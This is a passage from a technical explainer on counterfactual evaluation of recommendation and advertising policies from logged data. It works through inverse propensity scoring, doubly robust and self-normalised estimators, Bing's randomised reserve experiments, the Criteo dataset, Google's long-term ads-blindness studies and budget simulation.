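Comparing algorithms that learn was harder, because editors sometimes forced a story onto the page and the log did not record it. These stories raised or lowered the live click-through rates by amounts that varied from day to day. Li and colleagues therefore divided each algorithm's replayed click-through rate by its live one, and checked whether different algorithms had the same ratio on the same day. Over 16 days in May 2009, they compared showing everyone the most popular story with showing each of 18 age and gender groups its own favourite. The two ratios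 rose and fell together, with a slope of 1.019. Over 18 days in 2010, they compared the most-popular rule with a fully personalised model, and the slope was 1.113.

The researchers took both results as support for ranking algorithms by replay. The first is convincing, but the second suggests that replay may have favoured one kind of algorithm by around a tenth, nearly as much as LinUCB's 12.5% advantage over epsilon-greedy in the 2010 replay test. Replay is good enough to discard bad algorithms, but confirming a gain of a few percent still requires a live test.

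### Inverse propensity scoring

Few companies want to show customers items picked uniformly at random. More often, a system favours the items it ranks highest and occasionally shows others. The system's log is still useful if it includes the propensity, the probability with which the system made each choice. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) uses these probabilities, and statisticians have known the method since a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

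Each logged event consists of a context $x$, the action $a$ that the old policy took, its reward $r$ and its propensity $p$. For a new policy $\pi$, the estimate from $n$ events is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbb{1}[\pi(x_i)=a_i]}{p_i}\, r_i$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the new policy agrees with the log and 0 if not. As in replay, only agreements count. But an agreement on an action that the old policy seldom took counts for more, because it has to stand in for all the similar visits where the old policy did something else. The reason this works takes one line. For a given visit, average over the actions that the old policy might have taken:

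$$\sum_{a} p_a \cdot \frac{\mathbb{1}[\pi(x)=a]}{p_a}\, r_a = r_{\pi(x)}$$

The propensity cancels, leaving the reward for the action the new policy chooses. If the new policy also chooses at random, its probability of taking the logged action, $\pi(a \mid x)$, replaces the indicator, and each reward is weighted by $\pi(a \mid x)/p$.

Suppose a log covers 1,000 visits in which the old policy showed advertisement A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. It showed A 900 times and got 18 clicks, and it showed B 100 times and got 4 clicks. To estimate how a policy that always shows B would do, we give each click on B a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$, which makes 40 clicks in 1,000 visits, or 4%. For a policy that shows each advertisement half the time, a click on A has a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and a click on B has a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, so the total is $10 + 20 = 30$ clicks, or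 3%.

| New policy | Weight of a click on A | Weight of a click on B | Estimated CTR | Estimate with one more click on B | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.11 | 0 | 2% | 2% | 0.5 |
| Even mix | 0.56 | 5 | 3% | 3.5% | 1.0 |
| Always B | 0 | 10 | 4% | 5% | 2.0 |

One extra click moves the estimate for B by a percentage point. The 95% confidence interval around the 4% runs from about 0.1% to 7.9%, so the log provides little evidence that B is better than A. The estimate is about as precise as one from a live test that showed B 100 times, because the log records only 100 showings of B.

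Dividing B's clicks by its showings also gives 4% in this example, but this method fails when the old policy treats visitors differently. Suppose the old policy showed B to 900 of 1,000 sports fans, who click on it 8% of the time, and to 100 of 1,000 other visitors, who click 2% of the time. B's raw click-through rate is then 74 in 1,000, or 7.4%, but it would be 5% if everyone saw B. IPS counts each of the 72 clicks from sports fans as $1/0.9$ clicks and each of the other 2 as 10, which makes 100 clicks in 2,000 visits, the correct 5%.

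### A test on a search engine

In *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) tried IPS on the spelling corrector of a commercial search engine. When someone types "CCN", the engine has to decide whether to search for that, for "CNN", or for both. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, treated each combination of candidate queries as an action. The reward was an undisclosed measure based on clicks on the results page.

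Search companies normally judged such changes by the grades of paid raters. The researchers thought raters were poorly suited to this, because they could only guess what the person who typed "CCN" had wanted. They gave the query "tom cruise" as a similar example in ranking. A rater would naturally give the actor's official website a high grade, but the engine's logs suggested that people who type the query more often want news about him. However, raters' grades can be used to score any ranking, including one that no user has seen, and IPS gives clicks part of this advantage.

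For a week in late 2013, the engine added random choices for a small share of its users and logged about 15 million results pages. It always included the candidate query it scored highest and sent each of the others with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, higher for more promising ones. The researchers chose these probabilities to keep a quality measure based on raters' grades from falling much, so the raters' deliberate judgments limited how much the system could experiment.

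In the same week, the engine ran a different policy live on other users. The IPS estimates of that policy's daily click-through rates did not differ significantly from the actual rates. The estimates also matched how clicks were spread over positions on the page and how soon users clicked. Ignoring the propensities, which the researchers said was not uncommon in practice, led to much larger errors.

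They then used the method to choose a product change. They trained a model on similar data to predict whether sending a candidate query would help the click measure, and used IPS estimates of that measure to choose the model's settings. In a two-week A/B test, also judged on clicks, the new model beat the existing one by a statistically significant margin, though the researchers did not publish the size of the gain.

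The propensities have to be right, since the formula divides by them. If the system records a 1% probability for a choice it actually makes 2% of the time, each click on that choice counts twice as much as it should. Li, Chen and colleagues recommended checking whether each action appears about as often as its recorded propensities predict. Their checks had caught faults in earlier rounds of data collection.

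### Trading bias against variance

IPS is right on average, but a few rare actions with very large weights can make a single estimate badly wrong. Most later methods reduce this variance by accepting some bias or using extra information.

The crudest method is clipping, which caps the weights. In the example with two advertisements, a cap of 5 reduces the standard error for always showing B from 2 percentage points to 1, but it also reduces the estimate from 4% to 2%, the same as for A. Clipping makes rarely tried actions look worse than they are, so a policy chosen this way tends to stay close to the old one. That caution may be reasonable, but the engineers should be aware of it.

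Another approach uses a model of the rewards. The simplest version, the direct method, fits a model that predicts the reward of each action in each context, and then averages its predictions for the new policy's choices. The result has low variance, but it is only as good as the model, which has learned most about the actions the old policy liked. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two methods. Their estimator begins with the model's prediction $\hat q$ and uses IPS only to correct the model's errors:

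$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat q(x_i,\pi(x_i)) + \frac{\mathbb{1}[\pi(x_i)=a_i]}{p_i}\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

Suppose B had by chance received 125 of the 1,000 showings instead of 100, with 5 clicks. B's click-through rate is still 4%, but IPS now gives 5%, because it divides the clicks by the expected 100 showings instead of the actual 125. If a model predicts 3.5% for B, the doubly robust estimate is 3.5% plus a correction of about 0.6 percentage points, or 4.1%.

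The estimate is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are correct. If both are somewhat wrong, their errors multiply. Suppose B's true click-through rate is 4%, the model puts it one percentage point too high, and the true propensities are 10% lower than the recorded ones. The direct method is then wrong by 1 point, IPS by 0.4 points and the doubly robust estimate by 0.1 points.

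Dudík and colleagues tested these estimators on nine public classification data sets, hiding all but one randomly chosen answer per example. IPS and the doubly robust estimator had almost no bias, while the direct method's estimates of the error rate were off by 6 to 28 percentage points. The doubly robust estimator had clearly lower error than IPS on the small data sets and about the same error on several of the larger ones. The doubly robust estimator helped more when the researchers used the estimates to train a classifier. On a set of handwritten digits, one learning method had a 64% error rate when trained with IPS estimates and 9% with doubly robust estimates.

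Their test on real web data was narrower and did not involve choosing items for anyone. They estimated the average number of visits to a portal from a deliberately skewed sample of about 4 million browser cookies. The doubly robust estimator's error was on average 13.6% lower than that of IPS, a modest gain.

Self-normalisation needs no model and divides the sum of the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of events. In the log with 125 showings of B, the weighted rewards add up to 50 and the weights to 1,250, so the estimate is $50/1{,}250 = 4\%$. The division introduces a small bias that disappears as the log grows, and the estimate always stays within the range of the observed rewards. Replay on a finite log is also self-normalised, because it divides the clicks by the number of visits it kept.

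Self-normalisation became a standard choice partly because it has no settings to tune. Jeunen (2026) proved in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that in large samples it is no better than a simple alternative, and usually worse. The alternative subtracts a constant $\beta$ from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards. For large logs, self-normalisation is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to the new policy's true value, which is generally not the best constant. The best constant can be estimated from the log. The difference between the two methods is negligible when the new policy resembles the old one, and self-normalisation is still convenient when there is very little data.

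### Learning a policy from the log

Engineers who can score any policy on a log may want to search thousands or millions of policies for the highest score. This search favours policies that scored well by luck, because a policy that relies on rarely tried actions has a noisy score, and among many noisy scores some will be very high by chance.

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, dealt with this by penalising noise. In terms of rewards, their rule chooses the policy that maximises

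$$\hat V_M(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}}$$

where $\hat V_M$ is the IPS estimate with weights clipped at $M$, the square root is its standard error, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. Leaving out the clipping, we can apply the rule to a choice between the two advertisements. With $\lambda = 1$, B scores about 2.0 and A about 1.5, so the rule picks B. With $\lambda = 2$, B scores about 0 and A about 1.1, so the rule stays with A until there is more evidence. The rule accepts the risk of missing a good but uncertain policy in return for protection against a bad one that looks good.

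The rule beat plain IPS on all four data sets in a test with simulated logs, where a program had to attach several labels to each item. On one data set, the average number of wrong labels per item was 2.20 with the rule, 2.81 with plain IPS and 3.45 with the policy that had produced the log. On another, the rule only reduced the average from 0.921 to 0.918. Training on the full answers reduced the averages on these two data sets to 1.19 and 0.22, which shows how much information partial feedback leaves out.

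The same year, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, described another way for the search to go wrong. Suppose a system must match each of 100 inputs with one of 100 answers, and the reward is 2 for the right answer and 1 for any other. The log's policy picks answers at random. Now consider a policy that repeats whatever answer the log contains for each input. Every logged answer gets a weight of 100, so IPS gives this policy a score of at least 100, though the highest possible reward is 2. The score is high because the policy agrees with the log, whether or not the logged answers were good. Self-normalisation corrects this by dividing by the sum of the weights. The copying policy then scores close to 1, and the best policy scores 2 as long as the log contains at least one right answer. Their learning rule consistently did better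 when it used the self-normalised estimate.

### Actions the old policy never tried

All the weighting methods require that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If a network never showed advertisement C, the IPS estimate for always showing C is zero, however appealing C is, and collecting more data under the same policy doesn't help. The doubly robust estimator will give a figure for C, but that figure comes entirely from the model's prediction. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that when the old policy never tried some actions, it is easy to construct cases in which learning from its log goes wrong even with unlimited data.

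The log of a system that does not explore cannot be used to judge a new selection rule. In simulated tests, the gain from counterfactual risk minimisation disappeared as the old policy became nearly deterministic. A company therefore has to decide to add randomness before it collects the data.

### Very large action sets

A video site or a shop may have millions of items, and the weights grow with the number of actions. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, Saito and Joachims (2022) found that the mean squared error of IPS rose more than 300-fold when they increased the number of actions from 10 to 5,000 with the same amount of data. The doubly robust estimator also got much worse.

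One way to reduce the large weights in IPS is to weight by descriptions of the actions, such as a film's genre, instead of the actions themselves. Suppose a log comes from a policy that picks at random among 1,000 films, 50 in each of 20 genres, and a new policy always recommends one particular thriller. Under IPS, only about one event in 1,000 counts, with a weight of 1,000. If we weight by genre, about one in 20 counts, with a weight of 20. We can also estimate results for a film that the old policy never showed, using other films in its genre.

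The estimate is unbiased only if the description captures everything about the film that affects the reward. In this example, an exceptionally good thriller gets the score of an average one. A more detailed description reduces this bias but brings back the large weights, and Saito and Joachims found that leaving some details out often made the estimate more accurate. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes the descriptions from inside a model trained to predict rewards, so they don't have to be written by hand.

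Ranked lists make the problem much worse. There are about $6 \times 10^{19}$ ways to fill ten places from 100 items, so a log will almost never contain the exact list that a new policy would show. Researchers therefore often assume that the response to an item at a given position does not depend on the other items in the list, and estimate each position separately. Under this assumption, Jeunen's result on constants extends to ranked lists, position by position. The assumption is often false, since a good first result leaves less reason to click on the second.

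Work published in 2025 and 2026 has shifted attention from estimating how well a policy would perform to learning a better one. Aouali and Sakhi, who work at the advertising company Criteo, argue in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) that a more accurate estimator often fails to produce a better policy because the search for the best policy gets stuck. They show that with objectives based on IPS, training can stall for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions, and can settle on any of a huge number of mediocre solutions. Most estimators designed for large action sets have the same problem, because the policy being trained still has to spread its probability over every item.

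They compared these methods with a much simpler objective:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(r_i,p_i)\,\log \pi(a_i \mid x_i)$$

This objective trains the policy to imitate the log's choices, each weighted by $g$, which depends on the reward and the propensity. For simple models, every local maximum of the objective is also a global maximum, so training reliably finds the best solution. On recommendation data with 60,000, 200,000 and one million items, an objective's ease of training predicted the quality of the resulting policy better than its accuracy in estimating the policy's value. Policies trained with the simple objective were competitive and often better.

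This helps a company find a good policy from its logs, but the simple objective does not estimate the policy's value. The company would still need an estimator or a live test to measure how good the policy is before launch. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), a thesis, still treats reliable learning from a fixed log with many actions as a fundamental question.

### Visitors who change

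Like the bandit algorithms, these methods treat each visit as a separate draw, so they estimate what would happen if the new policy made one choice for a visitor whose other visits went on as before. In Yahoo's random log, for example, visitors who saw a sensational story had mostly seen ordinary stories on their other visits. Their clicks show how people respond to an occasional sensational story, but people may respond very differently after a month under a policy that always picks the most sensational one. Repeated views in the 2009 test caused a small version of this problem, which the researchers could correct only because they knew what to look for.

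In principle, a company could treat a series of visits as one action, with the visitor's return next month as the reward. This would not work with a random log because there are too many possible actions. With 20 stories to choose from at each of ten visits, a random policy has a one in $20^{10}$ chance, or about one in ten trillion, of showing a visitor exactly the series that the new policy would have chosen.

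## What did counterfactual analysis do for advertising, and what did it miss?

News sites count clicks as a rough measure of what readers value. A search engine that sells advertising has a more direct reason to count them, because advertisers usually pay only when someone clicks. Before its engineers change the system, they want to know how the change would affect clicks and revenue. Counterfactual analysis uses logs to estimate what would have happened in the logged weeks if one part of the system had been different.

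### From click probability to price

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, describe the auction behind the advertisements on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Each advertiser lists keywords and bids the most it will pay for a click. When someone types a matching query, a statistical model estimates the probability of a click on each eligible advertisement in each position on the page. The engine multiplies this estimate by the bid to get a rank-score:

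$$r_{i,p}(x) = b_i\, q_{i,p}(x)$$

Here $b_i$ is the bid for advertisement $i$, and $q_{i,p}(x)$ is its estimated click probability in position $p$ for search $x$. The engine picks the set of advertisements with the highest total score, leaving out any whose score is below a minimum called the reserve. Each winner pays the smallest bid that would have kept its place. The example below has three advertisers and a reserve of 0.03, and it ignores differences between positions.

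| Advertisement | Bid | Estimated click probability | Rank-score | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 5% | 0.10 | $1.60 |
| B | $4.00 | 2% | 0.08 | $3.00 |
| C | $1.00 | 6% | 0.06 | $0.50 |

A beats B with half the bid because people are more likely to click on A. An error in the estimated click probability can change the price as well as the order. If the model put A's probability at 8%, A would keep first place but pay only $1.00 per click, since $1.00 × 8% would match B's score. The model therefore has to estimate the probabilities accurately, not just rank the advertisements correctly.

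This explains why clicks became the training target. The auction formula needs a click probability, and each time an advertisement is shown, the system gets a labelled example without paying anyone to label it. Paid raters can judge whether an advertisement suits a query, but they can't tell what percentage of the people who type the query will click on it. YouTube could later switch its target to watch time, but a search engine that charges by the click still needs to predict clicks.

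Bottou and colleagues acknowledged that clicks alone were a poor guide to a search engine's long-run interests. Some advertisers wrote deceptive advertisements that drew many clicks and led to spam sites. People who saw too many irrelevant advertisements might learn to ignore them all, or switch to a competitor. Search engines had therefore added terms for user satisfaction or advertisement relevance to the rank-score, using additional statistical models to estimate them.

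### A misleading correlation

Bottou and colleagues used a proposed change to Bing's click model to show how easy it is to draw wrong conclusions from logs. Bing displayed its most prominent advertisements in a block called the mainline and others in a sidebar. The existing model estimated each advertisement's click probability without considering its neighbours. The question was whether it would help to include the attractiveness of the top mainline advertisement when estimating clicks on the one below.

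The researchers drew two groups of 2,000 pages from three hours of traffic. The model's estimate for the top advertisement was below 15% in one group and 15% or more in the other. They then counted clicks on the second advertisement.

| Estimate for the top advertisement | All pages | Pages with a low estimate for the second advertisement | Pages with a high estimate for the second advertisement |
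|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Across all pages, an attractive top advertisement seems to help the one below it, but within each type of page it seems to hurt. The likely explanation is the user's intention. Someone who wants to buy something clicks more on every advertisement, so pages with a strong top advertisement also tend to have a strong second one. The second advertisement had a high estimate on 500 of the pages where the top one did, and on only 176 of the pages where the top one had a low estimate.

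The numbers are too small to show even the direction of the effect. By a rough calculation, chance could easily produce any of the three differences in the table. Bottou and colleagues warned that another hidden cause could reverse the conclusion again.

Suppose, though, that the attractive top advertisement does take clicks from the second. The new model would then be more accurate, and it would lower its click estimates for second advertisements on commercial searches. Fewer of them would clear the reserve, more would move to the sidebar, and Bing would probably lose clicks and money. So a more accurate click model can make the system that uses it worse. The engineers could adjust the reserves to compensate, but the logs don't show what the result would be.

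### The advertising system as a chain of causes

To reason about such changes, Bottou and colleagues wrote the system as a chain of equations, each of which computes an effect from its direct causes:

1. The user's intention produces a query.
2. The query and the advertisers' inventory determine the eligible advertisements and their bids.
3. Statistical models compute the scores, meaning the click probabilities and reserves.
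4. The auction turns advertisements, bids and scores into a set of displayed advertisements, called the slate, and a price for each click.
5. The user sees the slate and clicks or doesn't.
6. Clicks and prices determine revenue.

The engineers know exactly how the middle steps and the last one work because they wrote them, but they don't know how people form queries or decide to click.

A proposed change replaces one equation and leaves the others alone. The probability of any logged page is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If we divide its probability under the new system by its probability under the old one, every unchanged step cancels, including the two that nobody knows. For a new way of computing scores, the estimated number of clicks per page is

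$$Y^* \approx \frac{w_1 y_1 + \dots + w_n y_n}{n}, \qquad w_i = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(q_i \mid x_i, a_i)}{P_{\text{old}}(q_i \mid x_i, a_i)}$$

where $y_i$ is the number of clicks on page $i$ and $w_i$ is the page's weight. The weight compares how likely the page's scores $q_i$ were under the new and the old scoring rules, given the query $x_i$ and the eligible advertisements $a_i$. This is inverse propensity scoring again, applied to a number that can vary continuously instead of to a choice among a few items, and it again needs some randomness in the old scores.

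### Randomising the reserve

The researchers tested the method on Bing's mainline reserves, which control how many advertisements appear in the prominent block. They wanted to know how Bing would have performed if it had multiplied all these reserves by the same constant.

Over five weeks and 22 million results pages, Bing multiplied the mainline reserves by a new random number for each page. The multipliers averaged 1, and 95% of them were between 0.52 and 1.74. Bing randomised by page view rather than by user so that no user would see high or low reserves consistently enough to react to them.

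To estimate the effect of raising reserves by 20%, the researchers give more weight to pages that happened to draw high multipliers. A page with a multiplier of 0.7 gets a weight of about 0.44, one with a multiplier of 1 gets 0.91, and one with a multiplier of 1.4 gets 1.8. They can use the same log to estimate the effect of a 10% cut, or of a rise that applies only to some queries, because only the weights change.

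Bottou and colleagues estimated mainline advertisements, clicks and revenue per page in this way and plotted them against the change in the reserves. The revenue estimates were the noisiest because a few very competitive queries command high prices. The estimates closely matched measurements from a live group of equal size, whose reserves Bing had cut by about 18% during the same weeks. This was a real test, but an 18% cut is well inside the range that the random multipliers covered.

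A third group saw the ordinary system without any randomness, as a baseline for measuring the effects of the random multipliers. The multipliers caused a small but statistically significant increase in the number of mainline advertisements per page. The differences in clicks and revenue were not significant.

The chain of equations also let the researchers make accurate estimates for a much wider range of reserves from the same log. Users see the slate but never the scores, so two multipliers that lead to the same slate must lead to the same clicks. Suppose a page's multiplier was 1.4, but any multiplier between 0.8 and 1.5 would have produced the same advertisements. The researchers can then compare the probabilities of drawing any multiplier in that range, rather than exactly 1.4. For reserves 20% higher, this lowers the page's weight from 1.8 to about 1.06, and weights closer to 1 produce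 steadier estimates.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Estimates get worse as the proposed setting moves away from what Bing tried. For reserves three times as high, a page with a multiplier of 2.5 would get a weight of about 150, and fewer than one page in a thousand drew a multiplier that large. Bottou and colleagues dealt with this by setting to zero any weight above the fifth largest in the data.

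Throwing pages away biases the estimate, but the size of the bias has a bound. If a page can have at most $M$ clicks, and the remaining weights average $\hat W$ instead of 1, the missing share $1 - \hat W$ could have contributed anything from zero to $M(1-\hat W)$. Leaving out a small correction for noise in $\hat W$, the true value lies in the range

$$\hat Y - \epsilon \;\le\; Y^* \;\le\; \hat Y + M(1-\hat W) + \epsilon$$

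where $\hat Y$ is the estimate from the remaining pages and $\epsilon$ is the ordinary sampling error. Suppose $\hat Y$ is 0.030 clicks per page, $M$ is 1, $\hat W$ is 0.98 and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. The true value is then between 0.029 and 0.051.

Almost all of that width comes from the missing 2%, which the researchers call the inner interval. It measures how much the experiment failed to explore, so running the same experiment for another five weeks wouldn't shrink it. The engineers would need to randomise over a wider range. The outer interval is the sampling error, which more data of the same kind does shrink. Separating the two is a practical improvement on a single error bar because the engineers can tell whether they need wider randomisation or more data.

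The researchers also used the range to choose settings automatically, by searching for the setting with the highest lower limit, which is the best performance that the data could guarantee. LinUCB instead adds a margin to uncertain options, because it is choosing what to try next and then gets the result.

They applied the rule to the reserves and to a "squashing" exponent, which shrinks the influence of the estimated click probabilities on the rank-score. The data came from 12 million pages over four weeks, with both settings randomised. They aimed to maximise the estimated value of the clicks to advertisers, with a limit on the average number of mainline advertisements, because maximising revenue might have raised prices without improving the advertisements.

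### Advertisers who change their bids

All these estimates assume that users and advertisers don't react to the change. Bottou and colleagues called this the isolation assumption and recommended tracking other measures, such as the relevance of advertisements as estimated by human judges, to catch its failures. Deliberate judgments therefore had a place as a check on changes chosen for clicks or revenue.

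For advertisers, they went further and modelled the reaction. Suppose an advertiser gets five more clicks a day by raising its bid by ten cents, and pays $10 more in total. Each extra click costs $2. If the advertiser has settled on its current bid after trying others, a click must be worth about $2 to it, since otherwise it would bid more or less. In general, an advertiser $a$ with bid $b_a$, expected clicks $Y_a$ and expected cost $Z_a$ values a click at

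$$V_a = \frac{\partial Z_a / \partial b_a}{\partial Y_a / \partial b_a}$$

Measuring these slopes requires random changes in bids, but a search engine can't randomise a bid without charging the advertiser for a bid it never made. It can instead multiply the click probability by a random factor. The rank-score is the bid times the click probability, so this changes the slate in exactly the same way, and the engine can still compute prices from the actual bids. Once the engineers have every active advertiser's value, they can solve for how all the bids would shift after a very small change to the system.

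Unlike the reserve experiment, this part was not tested live, and the paper lists several weaknesses. Advertisers whose advertisements seldom appear provide too little data, and some advertisers bid absurdly high amounts in the hope that the pricing rule will protect them. The method also covers only small changes, made slowly enough for bids to settle. The same approach could in principle cover users who lose patience with bad advertisements, but that would need experiments on how users respond to advertisement quality, and the paper describes this work as unfinished.

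### The Criteo test

Few outsiders could check such methods on real advertising logs until Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues released a data set from Criteo in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016). After Criteo won the space for a banner, its system chose which products to show there. It picked them at random, with higher probabilities for products it scored higher. The data set included each banner's propensity, which is the probability that the system would choose it, and used clicks as the reward.

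The data set contains over 103 million banner impressions, with one to six products per banner. To save space, Criteo kept every banner that got a click and a random tenth of the rest. The data therefore represent nearly a billion impressions, and analyses have to count each unclicked banner ten times.

The researchers first checked whether the weights averaged 1, as they should for any new policy if the propensities are right. For a policy that picks products uniformly at random, the average was 0.98 for banners with one product but 0.51 for banners with six, with a 99% margin of 0.07. The interval excluded 1 because a few banners with weights as high as $2 \times 10^{15}$ almost never appear in a sample. The researchers therefore limited the main comparison to 21 million banners with a single product.

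They split these into thirds, one each for training, choosing settings and testing. All the learning methods used the same kind of simple linear scoring of products and differed only in their training objectives.

| Policy | Estimated clicks per 10,000 showings | 99% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 44.7 | 2.1 |
| Criteo's logging policy | 53.5 | 0.2 |
| Regression: predict clicks, show the highest | 48.4 | 3.3 |
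| Inverse propensity scoring | 54.1 | 2.5 |
| Doubly robust | 57.4 | 14.0 |
| Counterfactual risk minimisation | 58.0 | 3.4 |

Showing the product predicted most likely to be clicked did worse than the policy that produced the log. Training directly on inverse propensity scores roughly matched the logging policy, and counterfactual risk minimisation, which penalises noisy estimates, improved on the logging policy by about 8%. The doubly robust result is too uncertain to rank.

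These estimates come from a log, and nobody reports having run the winning policy live. Two of the researchers had invented the winning method, and they compared it with a linear regression model, a fairly weak baseline. Even so, the result fits the Bing example, in that a model can predict clicks fairly well on average and still choose badly.

Lefortier and colleagues motivated this work by contrasting it with "the industry standard of using expert judgments for training". That phrase describes search ranking better than advertising, where the auction needed click probabilities from the start. But it does show that in 2016 some researchers saw paid judgments as the established source of training data and user behaviour as the newer alternative.

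### Users who learn to ignore advertisements

Even a perfect estimate of next week's clicks can mislead if users later change their habits. Microsoft's *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine that makes its results worse. People search more at first because they haven't found what they wanted, and later they leave.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang set out to measure such changes in Google's search advertising in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015). They called a decline in people's tendency to click on advertisements "ads blindness", and a rise "sightedness". Running an A/B test for months doesn't isolate this effect. If version B shows more advertisements, its users differ from the control group both because of what they see today and because of what they have learned. The learned part is usually much smaller,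 and seasonal changes or other updates to the system can hide it.

Their solution was to run the A/B test for months, then give both groups the same version again and compare their clicking. Any difference during this "post-period" must come from what the users had experienced before. They also gave both groups the same version before the test, to check that the groups started out alike.

This design gives no result until the test is over. To track the learning during the test, the researchers added another group that saw version B, with members chosen afresh each day from a large pool of people who otherwise saw the ordinary version. On any given day, this group and the long-term group both saw B, but only the long-term group had been seeing it for weeks. In practice, Google randomised cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a returning browser.

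Suppose a version with more advertisements raises revenue by 8% on its first day, and its long-term users end up clicking 10% less than people who are new to it. Its eventual revenue is $1.08 \times 0.90 = 0.97$ of the original, a loss that a one-week test would have reported as a gain. The researchers tracked ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements. In each, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, and curves of the form

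$$\Delta(d) = \Delta_\infty\,(1 - e^{-kd})$$

fitted reasonably well, with $d$ the number of days and the same learning rate $k$ for all ten. Because the rate is shared, engineers can estimate the final change $\Delta_\infty$ from a study that stops before users have fully adjusted.

Users became more willing to click after seeing better advertisements and less willing after seeing worse ones. The researchers built simple models that predicted this long-run change from measures available in a short test. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang's *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on the same work, identifies these measures as the relevance of the advertisements and the quality of the pages they led to. Google's abstract of the paper doesn't mention whether paid raters or models of user behaviour supplied the measures, so the study can't safely be counted as a case of deliberate judgments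 steering an auction.

The evidence for the learning effect is strong because it rests on random assignment. The team also ran negative controls, and larger doses had larger effects. The evidence for the prediction models is weaker. Each data point required a study of about three months, so there were few of them, and the models didn't cover changes to the page's design, which were much harder to predict.

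The work led Google to change the ranking function in its auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing an advertisement, with more weight on users' satisfaction after a click. Google also used the prediction models to build a long-term metric for judging experiments and deciding what to launch. On smartphones, where the effects were strong, it cut the number of search advertisements by about 50% over two years. The researchers say this was good for both users and the business, though this is Google's own account of its decision. *Search ads and the importance of landing page navigation* describes a later Google model for the same problem, which predicts how easily people can navigate an advertiser's page.

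The long-term measure still relied on behaviour, because Google learned to predict how willing people would be to click in a few months' time. This corrected a short-sighted use of clicks without asking anyone whether the advertisements were useful. The experiments also randomised users, so they couldn't capture how advertisers would react, which Bottou and colleagues had modelled. The Bing team thought it was probably impossible to control for both users and advertisers in the same experiment.

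Companies that measure this kind of learning have generally built on Google's design, according to *Novelty and Primacy* (2021). But Microsoft typically ran more than 1,000 experiments a month, too many for a special design each time. *Novelty and Primacy* instead estimates the learned change from how an ordinary experiment's effect drifts over time, and Microsoft has used this method in many experiments. It takes less work, but a seasonal change can be mistaken for learning, an error Google's design was built to avoid.

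### Simulating budgets

Estimates that reweight individual pages from the logs also miss how one campaign's budget can affect other campaigns. A campaign drops out of the auctions once it reaches the spending limit its advertiser set. If a new pricing rule makes one campaign run out at noon instead of at six, its rivals face less competition all afternoon, spend faster and may run out sooner themselves.

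One approach is to replay every past auction in order under the new rule. But each auction depends on which campaigns still have money, so a computer has to process the auctions one after another, which takes too long for a large platform. *Counterfactual simulations for large scale systems with burnout variables* (Heymann, 2025) proposes estimating how fast each active campaign spends, finding the one that will run out of money first, and processing all the auctions up to that point in parallel. The method then removes that campaign and repeats.

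Suppose campaign A has $100 and spends an average of 5 cents per auction. Campaign B has $300 and spends an average of 6 cents per auction while A is active and 10 cents after A runs out. A runs out after 2,000 auctions, when B has spent $120. B's remaining $180 lasts another 1,800 auctions, so B runs out after 3,800. A calculation that ignored A's exit would have predicted that B would run out after 5,000.

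With thousands of campaigns, this takes too many rounds. Heymann therefore proposes another algorithm that estimates when budgets run out, which he identifies as the main difficulty, so the platform needs only one pass through the data. In his experiments, it estimated outcomes much more accurately and was still fast.

The simulation doesn't need random choices in the log, and it can consider much larger changes than reweighting can, but it makes strong assumptions. It treats the auctions as arriving in random order, and assumes that no single auction uses up much of a budget and that the exit of a small campaign never disrupts a large one. It also has to supply outcomes for advertisements that the platform never displayed. For a platform that charges by the click, this means relying on the click model, which Bottou and colleagues had advised against when the setting under test was meant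 to compensate for that model's errors. Heymann also leaves out long-term links between auctions, so the simulation treats a user who has spent three months learning to skip advertisements the same as one who hasn't.

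## Why did Netflix move from star ratings to viewing data?

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post, so it couldn't observe what customers watched at home. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) explains that a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film at all. Netflix therefore treated recommendation as the problem of predicting how many stars someone would give a film. It used customers' ratings as the input, the training target and the offline metric.

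### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to the first team that could predict ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released 100,480,507 ratings of one to five stars, which 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films between late 1999 and the end of 2005. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) reports that earlier public data sets were orders of magnitude smaller. Koren, Bell and Volinsky's team was leading the contest when the paper was published, and later won it as part of a larger group.

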